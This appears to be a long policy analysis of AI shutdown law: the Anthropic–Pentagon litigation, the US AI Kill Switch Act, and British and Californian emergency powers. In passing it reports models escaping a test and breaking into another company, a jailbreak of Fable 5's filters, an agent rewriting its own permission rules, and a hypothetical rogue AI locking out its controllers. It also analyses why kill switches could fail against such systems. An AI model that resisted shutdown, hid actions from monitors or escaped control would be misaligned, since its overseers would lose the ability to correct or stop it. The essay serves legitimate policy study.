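Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sole authority over challenges under the 2018 Act. Lin, in California, heard the case about section 3252 and the public bans, and suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's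 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that Section 3252 was about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. The law requires the department to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that it had. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close".

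The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive, because the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". He also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

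The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on free speech, because the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that it had acted because of the company's criticism. Lin's evidence on motive is strong, particularly the insults in the public announcements and the continued negotiations with an alleged saboteur. But the majority's reading of the 2018 Act did not depend on motive.

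Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress was targeting deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

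The decision may also discourage developers from keeping shutdown capabilities. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend their models, but a developer with that ability can also "deny" a customer the product's function. A developer that obeyed such a law could therefore risk exclusion under the 2018 Act, unless the law exempted military systems.

For now, Lin has set aside the section 3252 label, and the label under the 2018 Act remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted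 that it would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The Pentagon worried that a supplier would act on its own principles. A supplier can also cut someone off because its government leaves it little choice. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, partly over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss email service.

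Microsoft disputed part of this, saying it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and had never ceased or suspended its services to the court itself. It is unclear from Microsoft's statement whether the company or the court's own staff disabled the mailbox. Either way, Khan lost it because of a decision in Washington, and Microsoft would have risked penalties by continuing to serve him. The sanctions could be applied to his account without disrupting anyone else's email. By the end of October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package, according to the newspaper *Handelsblatt*.

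### What a customer can do, and what it costs

A contract is the cheapest protection. It can require notice before any suspension, limit the grounds for one and set damages. But damages would be paid long after an operation had failed, and a contract cannot oblige a supplier to break the law. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise is useful, but a company can still obey an order while fighting it in court. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, so by their account even the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the risk.

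Escrow goes further, because a neutral party keeps a copy of the weights and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or an unjustified suspension. Microsoft made a comparable promise for ordinary software, saying it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. Escrow for a frontier model is more expensive, because the customer needs chips and engineers standing by, and more dangerous, because there is one more copy for thieves to steal. A foreign customer would want that copy outside the supplier's country from the start, because export controls could block a later transfer. The copy also becomes outdated, and the customer needs the legal right to run and modify it. The Pentagon published a strategy for acquiring such rights in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*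 (2026) concludes from the Anthropic dispute that the strategy was "conflicted".

A customer that runs the model locally removes the supplier's ability to switch it off, but must pay for the hardware, the staff and the testing of each new version, and gives up the supplier's help in an emergency. Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. If the model began to act against its operators' intentions, Anthropic could only offer advice, and the Pentagon or whoever ran the machines would have to notice the problem and stop it. If the customer misuses the model, there may be nobody else to stop the misuse. According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot technically enforce its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing, or directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it could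 switch off the model was its lack of control, which also meant it could not prevent the uses it most objected to.

If a customer has a second supplier, each company can still stop its own model in an emergency, and the customer can move essential work to the other one. The customer has to pay for both systems, test them and train staff on them. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests how long a change can take without a replacement ready. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply stop buying Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. A second supplier protects the Pentagon better than it would protect the International Criminal Court, because US sanctions bind every American company at once, so the court would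 need a backup from a company that the US government can't control.

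## The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would give the United States a shutdown power written specifically for AI, with triggering conditions that companies could read in advance.

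In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and that the bill addresses the problems caused by that episode and by OpenAI's escaped models. But the bill's text probably would not have allowed an order in either case.

The quotations below come from the sponsor's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislative tracker entry, summarizes the introduced bill and gives the same thresholds, penalties and deadlines.

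### Which companies and models it covers

The bill defines "covered technology" as an AI system whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that the revenue threshold would probably limit the bill to major AI developers and systems builders. A cloud company that resells another firm's model could also qualify. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

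The revenue test works badly for new models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. If the test applies to each model separately, the law would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027. The text also allows a more sensible reading, in which Anthropic qualifies through its earlier models and the law then covers every sufficiently expensive model it builds. The difference matters because developers know least about a model's behaviour just after its release.

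Downloadable models are a harder problem because a developer that has published a model's weights could not fully comply. The bill only tells the Secretary, when deciding which developers to cover, to consider how they make weights available. Lieu seems to be concerned with closed-weight models instead. In a CNBC interview quoted in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

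The dollar thresholds could also change, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. In doing so, the Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that matters to national security, what the technology can do, and any other factor the Secretary considers relevant.

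This flexibility is reasonable because falling computing costs could soon make a fixed threshold useless. But the bill sets no minimum. The Secretary could lower the thresholds to catch one small developer, or raise them to spare a favoured one. Either change would require a formal rule, which agencies normally publish in draft for comment, so it would be slower and more visible than the private letter Anthropic received in June.

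### What a company must be able to do

The Secretary would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern";
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

Lieu's office says the bill would establish a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could still decide to require only the four blunt abilities. The timetable is also odd, because the mandatory rule is due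 after 90 days, while the voluntary standards explaining how to shut a system down are due after 180.

The bill doesn't require companies to detect anything, though detection seems to have failed at OpenAI in July. If a company took the full 15 days to report a similar escape, the Secretary might not learn of it until long after it ended.

The bill also has no exemption for military systems. If it applied to Claude Gov, Anthropic would have to add the same control that the Pentagon accused it of having.

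### What allows the Secretary to issue an order

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's computer networks. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The Secretary must then determine that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred:

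- **Sabotage of a shutdown.** Someone or something sabotages, or interferes with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
- **Serious harm.** The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
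- **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the serious-harm test sets a minimum level of damage. The loss-of-control test is the broadest, and the bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, gains access to its own weights, or disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context". The definition does not mention risk, although the Reuters article *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the test as covering a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. An office agent that rewrote one of its own permission rules to finish a spreadsheet would arguably meet the test. Something like this probably happens every week at a company with millions of users, so an official looking for a pretext could find one.

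The main protection against pretexts is the requirement that any action the Secretary orders be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A worldwide shutdown over the spreadsheet would be hard to defend, and a court would have a standard to apply, which it largely lacked in June. But the Secretary does not have to choose the least disruptive measure that would work, and the instruction to consider critical infrastructure covers the yearly rules but not emergency orders.

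In another respect, the trigger is narrower than the bill's supporters suggest. In the press release from Lieu's office, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another advocacy group, said the government needed to be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security. But the bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, and a threat to national security isn't one of the four kinds of incident. If a model would help anyone design a biological weapon on request but had not yet done so, the Secretary might have no grounds to act.

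### Suspending one customer

The clause most open to misuse concerns individual customers. A company must be able to suspend any account, user or use pattern that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a breach of the company's terms of service, or "a violation of law". The clause is not limited to serious crimes, does not specify how large the risk must be, and does not involve a judge.

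The Secretary's power here depends on how two parts of the bill fit together. The clause only requires the company to be *able* to suspend these customers. The power to order a suspension comes from the emergency section, which requires a covered incident and a proportionate response. On a cautious reading, the Secretary could order an account suspended only if it had some connection with an incident that had already happened. If one customer's agent were attacking hospitals, suspending that customer would be far better than taking the model away from everyone.

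However, the emergency section lets the Secretary order "any of the actions" on the list of required abilities, and one of those actions is suspending people who might break the law. A Secretary could argue that once any incident has occurred, they can order anything on the list. I think a court would probably reject this argument because of the duty to act proportionately, but the bill would be safer if it ruled the argument out.

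The Secretary might not need to issue an order. An official could identify an account and ask the company to suspend it. The company would have the tool ready, and it would know that the same official rewrites the definitions every year and can impose large fines. In June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 after only a request.

The phrase "use pattern" also covers much more than "account". Suppose an official named requests for help planning a road blockade as a pattern, because blocking a road is usually illegal. The company might then cut off a group of protesters along with a novelist writing about a blockade. To find everyone who fits the pattern, it would have to scan all its customers' requests. Developers already scan for some dangerous uses, but under this clause a government official could tell them what else to look for.

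### Records, inspections and secrecy

After an order, the company must preserve the system's weights and telemetry. Investigators would need these to work out what went wrong, and a company that wanted to hide its mistakes would have a reason to delete them. But the bill doesn't define telemetry. For a model used over the internet, it could mean error logs and processor loads, or it could include everything users typed and the model answered. The bill sets no limit on how long the company must keep these records, and doesn't require it to remove those of people who had nothing to do with the incident.

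The Secretary must then verify that the company has obeyed, using an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary may also subpoena documents and testimony. These powers could let the Secretary see what people had been doing with the model. Other federal laws may still protect the contents of customers' conversations, but this bill adds no privacy protection.

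Most of this would be hard for outsiders to check. Any nonpublic information a company submits would be exempt from federal, state and local open-records laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, because incident reports would describe unfixed security flaws, and companies would be more candid if competitors couldn't read them. But the exemption would never expire, and nobody would have to publish even a summary.

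Two duties partly make up for this. The company must notify its operators and users of an order, as far as practicable, and tell them how it might affect them. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and the actions ordered. Both would have improved on the June order, but the report to Congress has no deadline and doesn't have to be public. The duty to notify users applies only to formal orders, so a customer suspended after an informal request might never learn that the government was involved.

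### Challenging an order

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary, who issued the order, also decides this first appeal. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition is treated as refused.

The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. This is the bill's only independent check on a particular order, and it comes after the model has gone offline. The bill does not give the court a deadline. The court could presumably use its ordinary powers to suspend an order during its review, but it declined to do this for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. It might also refuse a company that had lost access to its own product for a few weeks.

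Few companies could afford to disobey while they waited. After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency section. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, which equals the bill's annual revenue threshold for coverage. A minor or technical violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days.

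The bill gives the right of appeal only to the company that received the order, so customers have no part in this process. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June shutdown when Anthropic did not, could not have appealed under the bill. This is a serious omission, because a developer may prefer to negotiate while its customers bear much of the harm.

An order under the bill would also never expire. The Secretary wouldn't have to renew it, review it or say what the company must do to have it lifted. If a company took four months to repair a model, both deadlines for an appeal would have passed, and the bill would give it no further procedure for getting the order lifted. The company could write to the Secretary, who would have no duty to reply. An order that was justified on the first day could therefore become a way to keep a company out of the market.

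### The June order under the bill's rules

If the bill had been in force on 12 June 2026 and had covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Secretary of Homeland Security, rather than the Commerce Secretary, would have had to find that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred.

Three of them are easy to rule out. No public account of the episode describes deaths or $100 million in damage, nobody alleged that either model had hidden anything from its monitors, and nobody had sabotaged a shutdown. Amodei reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5, but the withdrawal would have been voluntary, so the request wasn't an instruction to shut down.

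That leaves loss of control. The government could have argued that a jailbroken Fable 5 did security work that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, and so disobeyed its developer in a high-stakes context. This argument has some merit, but a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user asks rather than pursuing a goal of its own, and the bill's examples are mostly about systems that escape human control. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which is roughly what Amazon's researchers seem to have been doing.

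The case against Mythos 5 would have been even weaker, because the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters. A China-linked group was reportedly suspected of having gained access to Mythos, but that concerned people's conduct and would have counted only if they had used the model to cause damage on the scale the bill requires.

The order would therefore probably have been unlawful under the bill. Even if a court had accepted the loss-of-control argument, the government would have struggled to show that taking both models away from every foreigner was proportionate to a flaw that Anthropic could address with a better filter. The bill's procedure would have helped Anthropic less. The company would have had until 14 June to petition the Secretary, who could have let the petition fail by 19 June without responding. The deadline for going to court would have been 11 August, six weeks after the government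 actually lifted the controls.

None of this would have prevented the real order, because the bill does not mention export controls. The Commerce Secretary could still have sent the same letter under the same regulations. Anthropic might have argued that Congress expected officials to use the bill's specific procedure for shutting down models, but without explicit wording that argument would have been uncertain. An official with poor evidence would therefore have every reason to use export controls instead of the new law.

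Congress could fix this by stating that export controls do not apply to using a model that stays on its developer's servers. The government could still stop a company from sending model weights abroad, which is much closer to what export law is for.

The bill also fits the OpenAI incident badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment and entered another company's computers. That seems like common sense, but the sponsors should have settled it in the bill so that nobody has to argue about it in an emergency. The sponsor's text is dated eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so Lieu's staff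 may have written the exclusion to protect ordinary safety research, without imagining that a test could lead to a real break-in.

### Would the switch be a target?

The main security objection is that a law requiring shutdown capabilities would give attackers a valuable new target. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that the bill would solve one security problem by "building a point of failure into technologies we depend on". AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so an attacker who took control of a developer's shutdown mechanism might be able to disrupt all of them at once. The piece makes the same objection to the Chip Security Act, a separate bill about AI chips.

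The sponsors' case mostly addresses whether the capability should exist. Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can stop their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster, and expects that companies able to stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. These are reasonable arguments for requiring a shutdown capability, but they don't explain how to prevent outsiders from using it.

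For models that run on the developer's own servers, the bill would add little to the existing danger apart from the possibility of a forged order. The developer can already turn these models off, as Anthropic did in June, and so can an attacker who takes over its administrative systems. The bill does not require the government to have direct access to those systems, because the Secretary's order goes to the company, whose staff carry it out.

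The objection is much stronger for models that run elsewhere. If a company had to be able to shut down a copy inside a customer's closed network, it would need to build a connection that doesn't exist today, and attackers could use that connection to get in. Hospitals and utilities that run their own copies to avoid depending on a supplier would lose some of that independence. The bill could avoid much of this by letting the operator of a closed system control the switch. It could also require backups for essential services, which the Secretary currently only has to consider.

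A shutdown mechanism might also fail against the systems that people most want to stop. An opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A switch that depended on those servers would then be useless. The bill partly accounts for this by treating interference with a shutdown as an incident, but ordering a company to shut down machines it no longer controls would achieve little.

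### Other bills, and the prospects for this one

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has separately proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, it would require AI companies to build an emergency shutdown button for their superintelligent models. Kennedy's proposal appears narrower than the House bill, whose cost threshold would cover models already on sale.

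On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but there was little sign that it would. The day before Paul's objection, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Josh Hawley's AI safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

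The House bill has gathered more support, with 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. He would be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the post will put him among the leaders who set the agenda of a Democratic House.

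A new version could also become part of the debate over whether federal AI law should override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan AI oversight bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal standards could replace weaker state ones, but says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. His own bill overrides state law only on open records, so states could still write their own emergency powers.

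## British and Californian plans for emergency shutdown

On 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic, the British House of Commons debated an emergency power to shut down AI systems and the data centres that run them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water, health care and large data centres. The amendment's parliamentary page, Sobel's *Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), lists eleven other backers: Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs and one independent. The amendment placed its duties on data centre operators, whereas the American AI Kill Switch Act would bind developers.

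### What British ministers could have ordered

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the full text. The amendment did not create the power directly. It allowed ministers to write regulations that would let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

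- something had compromised one or more important computer networks;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it;
- the compromise was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is better than the American bill's in one respect, because ministers could have acted before anyone died. But "contributed to" is a low bar. If a criminal gang had used a chatbot to write the email that got it into a power company's network, that would probably have met the second condition.

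The amendment also did not require any connection between the emergency and the building that ministers chose to close, or require them to stop only the AI system if that would be enough. Melanie Ward, a Labour supporter of the amendment, told the Commons that it included proportionality (Hansard, 2026), but the text contains no such requirement. A court could still have struck down a plainly excessive order under ordinary British public law, though probably only after the building had been shut down.

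The Secretary of State would have had to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The order would have had no expiry date, and Parliament would have had no vote on whether it continued. Sobel said that any operator who received a direction could immediately ask the High Court to cancel it or award compensation, but the text let operators do this only against a separate set of enforcement powers.

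Those enforcement powers were the easiest part of the amendment to misuse. Failing to make the required preparations for a shutdown would have been a criminal offence. If ministers reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence, or might be about to, the regulations could have let them close its premises or turn off its systems, even without an emergency. For example, a minister could in principle have closed a data centre because its operator had failed to hold a required rehearsal.

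### What operators would have had to build and rehearse

Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, give the Secretary of State a secure channel for ordering one, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a real shutdown, they could not have reopened until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The amendment did not say who would decide whether those steps were good enough, so an official could have kept a data centre closed by repeatedly asking for more.

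Sobel expected the cost to be small, because only a few data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. He did not push the amendment to a vote.

Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed a stronger version. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it would have covered any AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The duties to install equipment and hold exercises would have applied to both data centres and the companies providing those systems, and people who neglected these duties could have gone to prison for up to two years. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

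Extending the clause to AI providers was an improvement, because a minister could then have ordered a company to withdraw one model without shutting down the building. But the new version added a subsection on penalties without correcting the cross-references, so the provision on the right to go to the High Court referred to the wrong subsections. Parliament's lawyers would presumably have fixed this error before the clause became law.

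Kidron separately proposed that certain AI products need approval from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, before their release in Britain. Companies would have had to show, among other things, that their products could not resist being shut down. The state could then have stopped a model before anyone depended on it, when stopping it does the least collateral damage. But officials could also have kept a critic's or a competitor's product off the market without issuing a shutdown order.

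### What else stops when a data centre stops

A large data centre often houses many unrelated customers. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the Lords debate said that data centres hold everything from hospital patient records to financial systems. A 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, gives some idea of the harm a shutdown could cause. Criminals made the company's files unusable, which disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. A single data centre may house the systems of several such suppliers.

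The damage also depends on how the shutdown works. To cut the power, the operator has to stop both the grid and backup supplies. Machines that lose power suddenly can lose recent work or corrupt their databases, and engineers may need hours or days to restart everything in the right order. Cutting the network connections does less damage because the machines keep running and their data stays intact, so service can return quickly. The AI system also keeps running, but it can no longer reach anything outside. Both methods are equally bad for a hospital during a working day while they last, because staff cannot open patients' records.

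Large customers can protect themselves by running copies of their systems in several places, but many smaller ones cannot afford to. The British government does not know how exposed it is, because nobody tracks across departments how much it depends on Amazon and Microsoft. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told the June debate that she had been asking for that figure for seven years. A minister ordering a shutdown would therefore be guessing about the effect on the state's own services.

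Customers would also have borne most of the loss, because the amendment offered access to the courts, and any compensation, to operators and AI providers but not to the hospitals or banks that used their services. Customers' contracts are unlikely to help. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service prohibited by law without being liable for the customer's losses.

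A switch for a whole building is therefore a more dangerous weapon than an order against one model. If a minister wanted to silence a newspaper, an order to withdraw a chatbot would leave the newspaper's website online, but an order to close the building where the website runs would take it down, and the minister could say that the target was an AI system on another floor. The threat of a shutdown might be enough, because the data centre's owner could drop the newspaper to protect its other tenants. A hostile government or a criminal who gained control of the switch could cause some of the disruption of a military attack on the data centre.

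Closing a building takes little more than its address, but closing it safely would require an up-to-date list of its tenants and the services that depend on them. That list would be valuable to a spy because it would show which building to attack to stop a particular hospital or bank.

### Why the government refused, and what it kept

On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, relaying a BBC report).

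That is a good argument about a model running in Texas, but a much weaker one about an agent attacking British hospitals from rented machines in London, where most of the country's data centres are. Stopping those machines could end the attack, at least until the agent started again somewhere else.

The government had given a different reason in June. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, said the bill already let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when an actual or threatened compromise of their systems created a national security risk. A direction could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. So Britain rejected a dedicated shutdown power while creating a more general one that can be used for some of the same purposes.

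The general power does less collateral damage when ministers use it to tell a single organisation to stop using a model, because everyone else keeps access. As under Sobel's amendment, the Secretary of State can trigger it, but a national security risk is enough, and the harm does not have to be catastrophic. The government told the Lords that there were strong safeguards and that ministers would use the power only where strictly necessary for national security. A minister who wanted to hurt a particular AI company could still tell its most important British customers, one after another, to stop using its model.

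A week before the refusal, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* describes what appears to be the same amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Officials would need powers like these to issue a precise shutdown order, but could also use them to learn a foreign company's secrets. Some MPs had feared that the bill would let data reach countries that use criminal charges to pursue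 dissidents. The government promised to share information only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

### California's position

Governor Gavin Newsom of California addressed emergency shutdown in an executive order on 18 September, a week after the British refusal. A governor can use such an order to make state agencies investigate a problem or draw up plans, but only the legislature can create a new offence or a lasting power over private companies.

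Unlike Britain, California is home to the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so state officials could serve an order on the people who run a model even if its servers were in another state. Such an order could stop the model without closing a building, but it would also affect users worldwide, as the June order did. That global reach would make it tempting to a governor in a dispute with a company or another country.

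Until the legislature acts, the governor's broadest tool is the California Emergency Services Act. The governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people or property face extreme peril, and the Act lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor can then take over private property, but the state must pay for it. The legislature can end the emergency by resolution, and courts can review the governor's actions. The Act was not written for AI, so it does not specify what evidence officials need about a model or whether they should stop the model before closing a building. The Act may also not be enough, since Colgan and colleagues concluded that state officials had no lawful way to quickly cut power to an escaped AI system.

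California's electricity companies already switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires. Regulators expect them to warn customers where possible, especially those who rely on medical equipment at home. Officials trying to stop an AI agent might not want to give a warning, because the agent could read it.

### Monitoring AI through the electricity supply

Regulators could also use electricity regulation to monitor and limit AI computing before an emergency. A very large data centre is hard to hide, and it usually needs permission to connect to the grid. Regulators could ask the owner who its main customers are, whether they will train frontier models or only run them, and whether backup generators would keep the site running during an emergency power cut. Auditors could check the answers. Sites that complied could get more power or a faster connection, and the grid operator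 could reduce the supply to sites that broke the rules.

Some of this already happens for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian electricity company, puts cryptocurrency miners in a separate customer category and can charge different connection costs if it finds that a customer misdescribed its computing. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year.

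A meter reveals much less than answers to these questions would. It shows how much power a site draws and when, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips at work. The pattern may also hint at whether the site is training models or running them for users. When thousands of chips train one model, they tend to work and pause together, so demand can swing sharply within seconds, whereas demand from inference tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. But batteries can smooth out the swings, and a site may do both kinds of work at once. A meter also cannot show whether a model is designing medicines or cyberattacks, or who is using it.

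Power readings are therefore most useful for finding large undeclared sites and for checking whether a declared site has grown. They would not reveal a small site running a stolen model, and a developer could avoid detection by generating its own power, dividing the work between sites or moving abroad.

The electricity company and often the grid operator already see a site's total consumption. The data-centre operator normally keeps readings for individual rows of machines to itself, unless a rule requires it to share them. The greater danger to privacy comes from the customer lists and descriptions of work, from which a government could learn who is computing what. One safeguard would be to give that information to a separate safety authority, which would tell the electricity company only whether a site had passed.

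Data centres may install the necessary controls anyway for financial reasons. Grid operators value customers that can reduce their demand during a shortage, and may offer them cheaper power or an earlier connection. But a remote control installed for this purpose could later serve as a shutdown switch, without the legal limits that a shutdown law might contain.

### When drills help

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* makes the boldest proposal for rehearsals. The advocacy group wants all advanced AI services to shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that refuse. Under its plan, governments could also stop several companies at once, and world leaders could warn each other and jointly shut down every system near a dangerous level of computing power. The group bases its plan on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour.

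The comparison with the hotline supports a less disruptive drill than the one ControlAI recommends. Testing the hotline shows that a message can get through, without requiring a missile launch. Data centre staff could likewise practise receiving a shutdown order and checking that it is genuine without cutting off services that a hospital uses.

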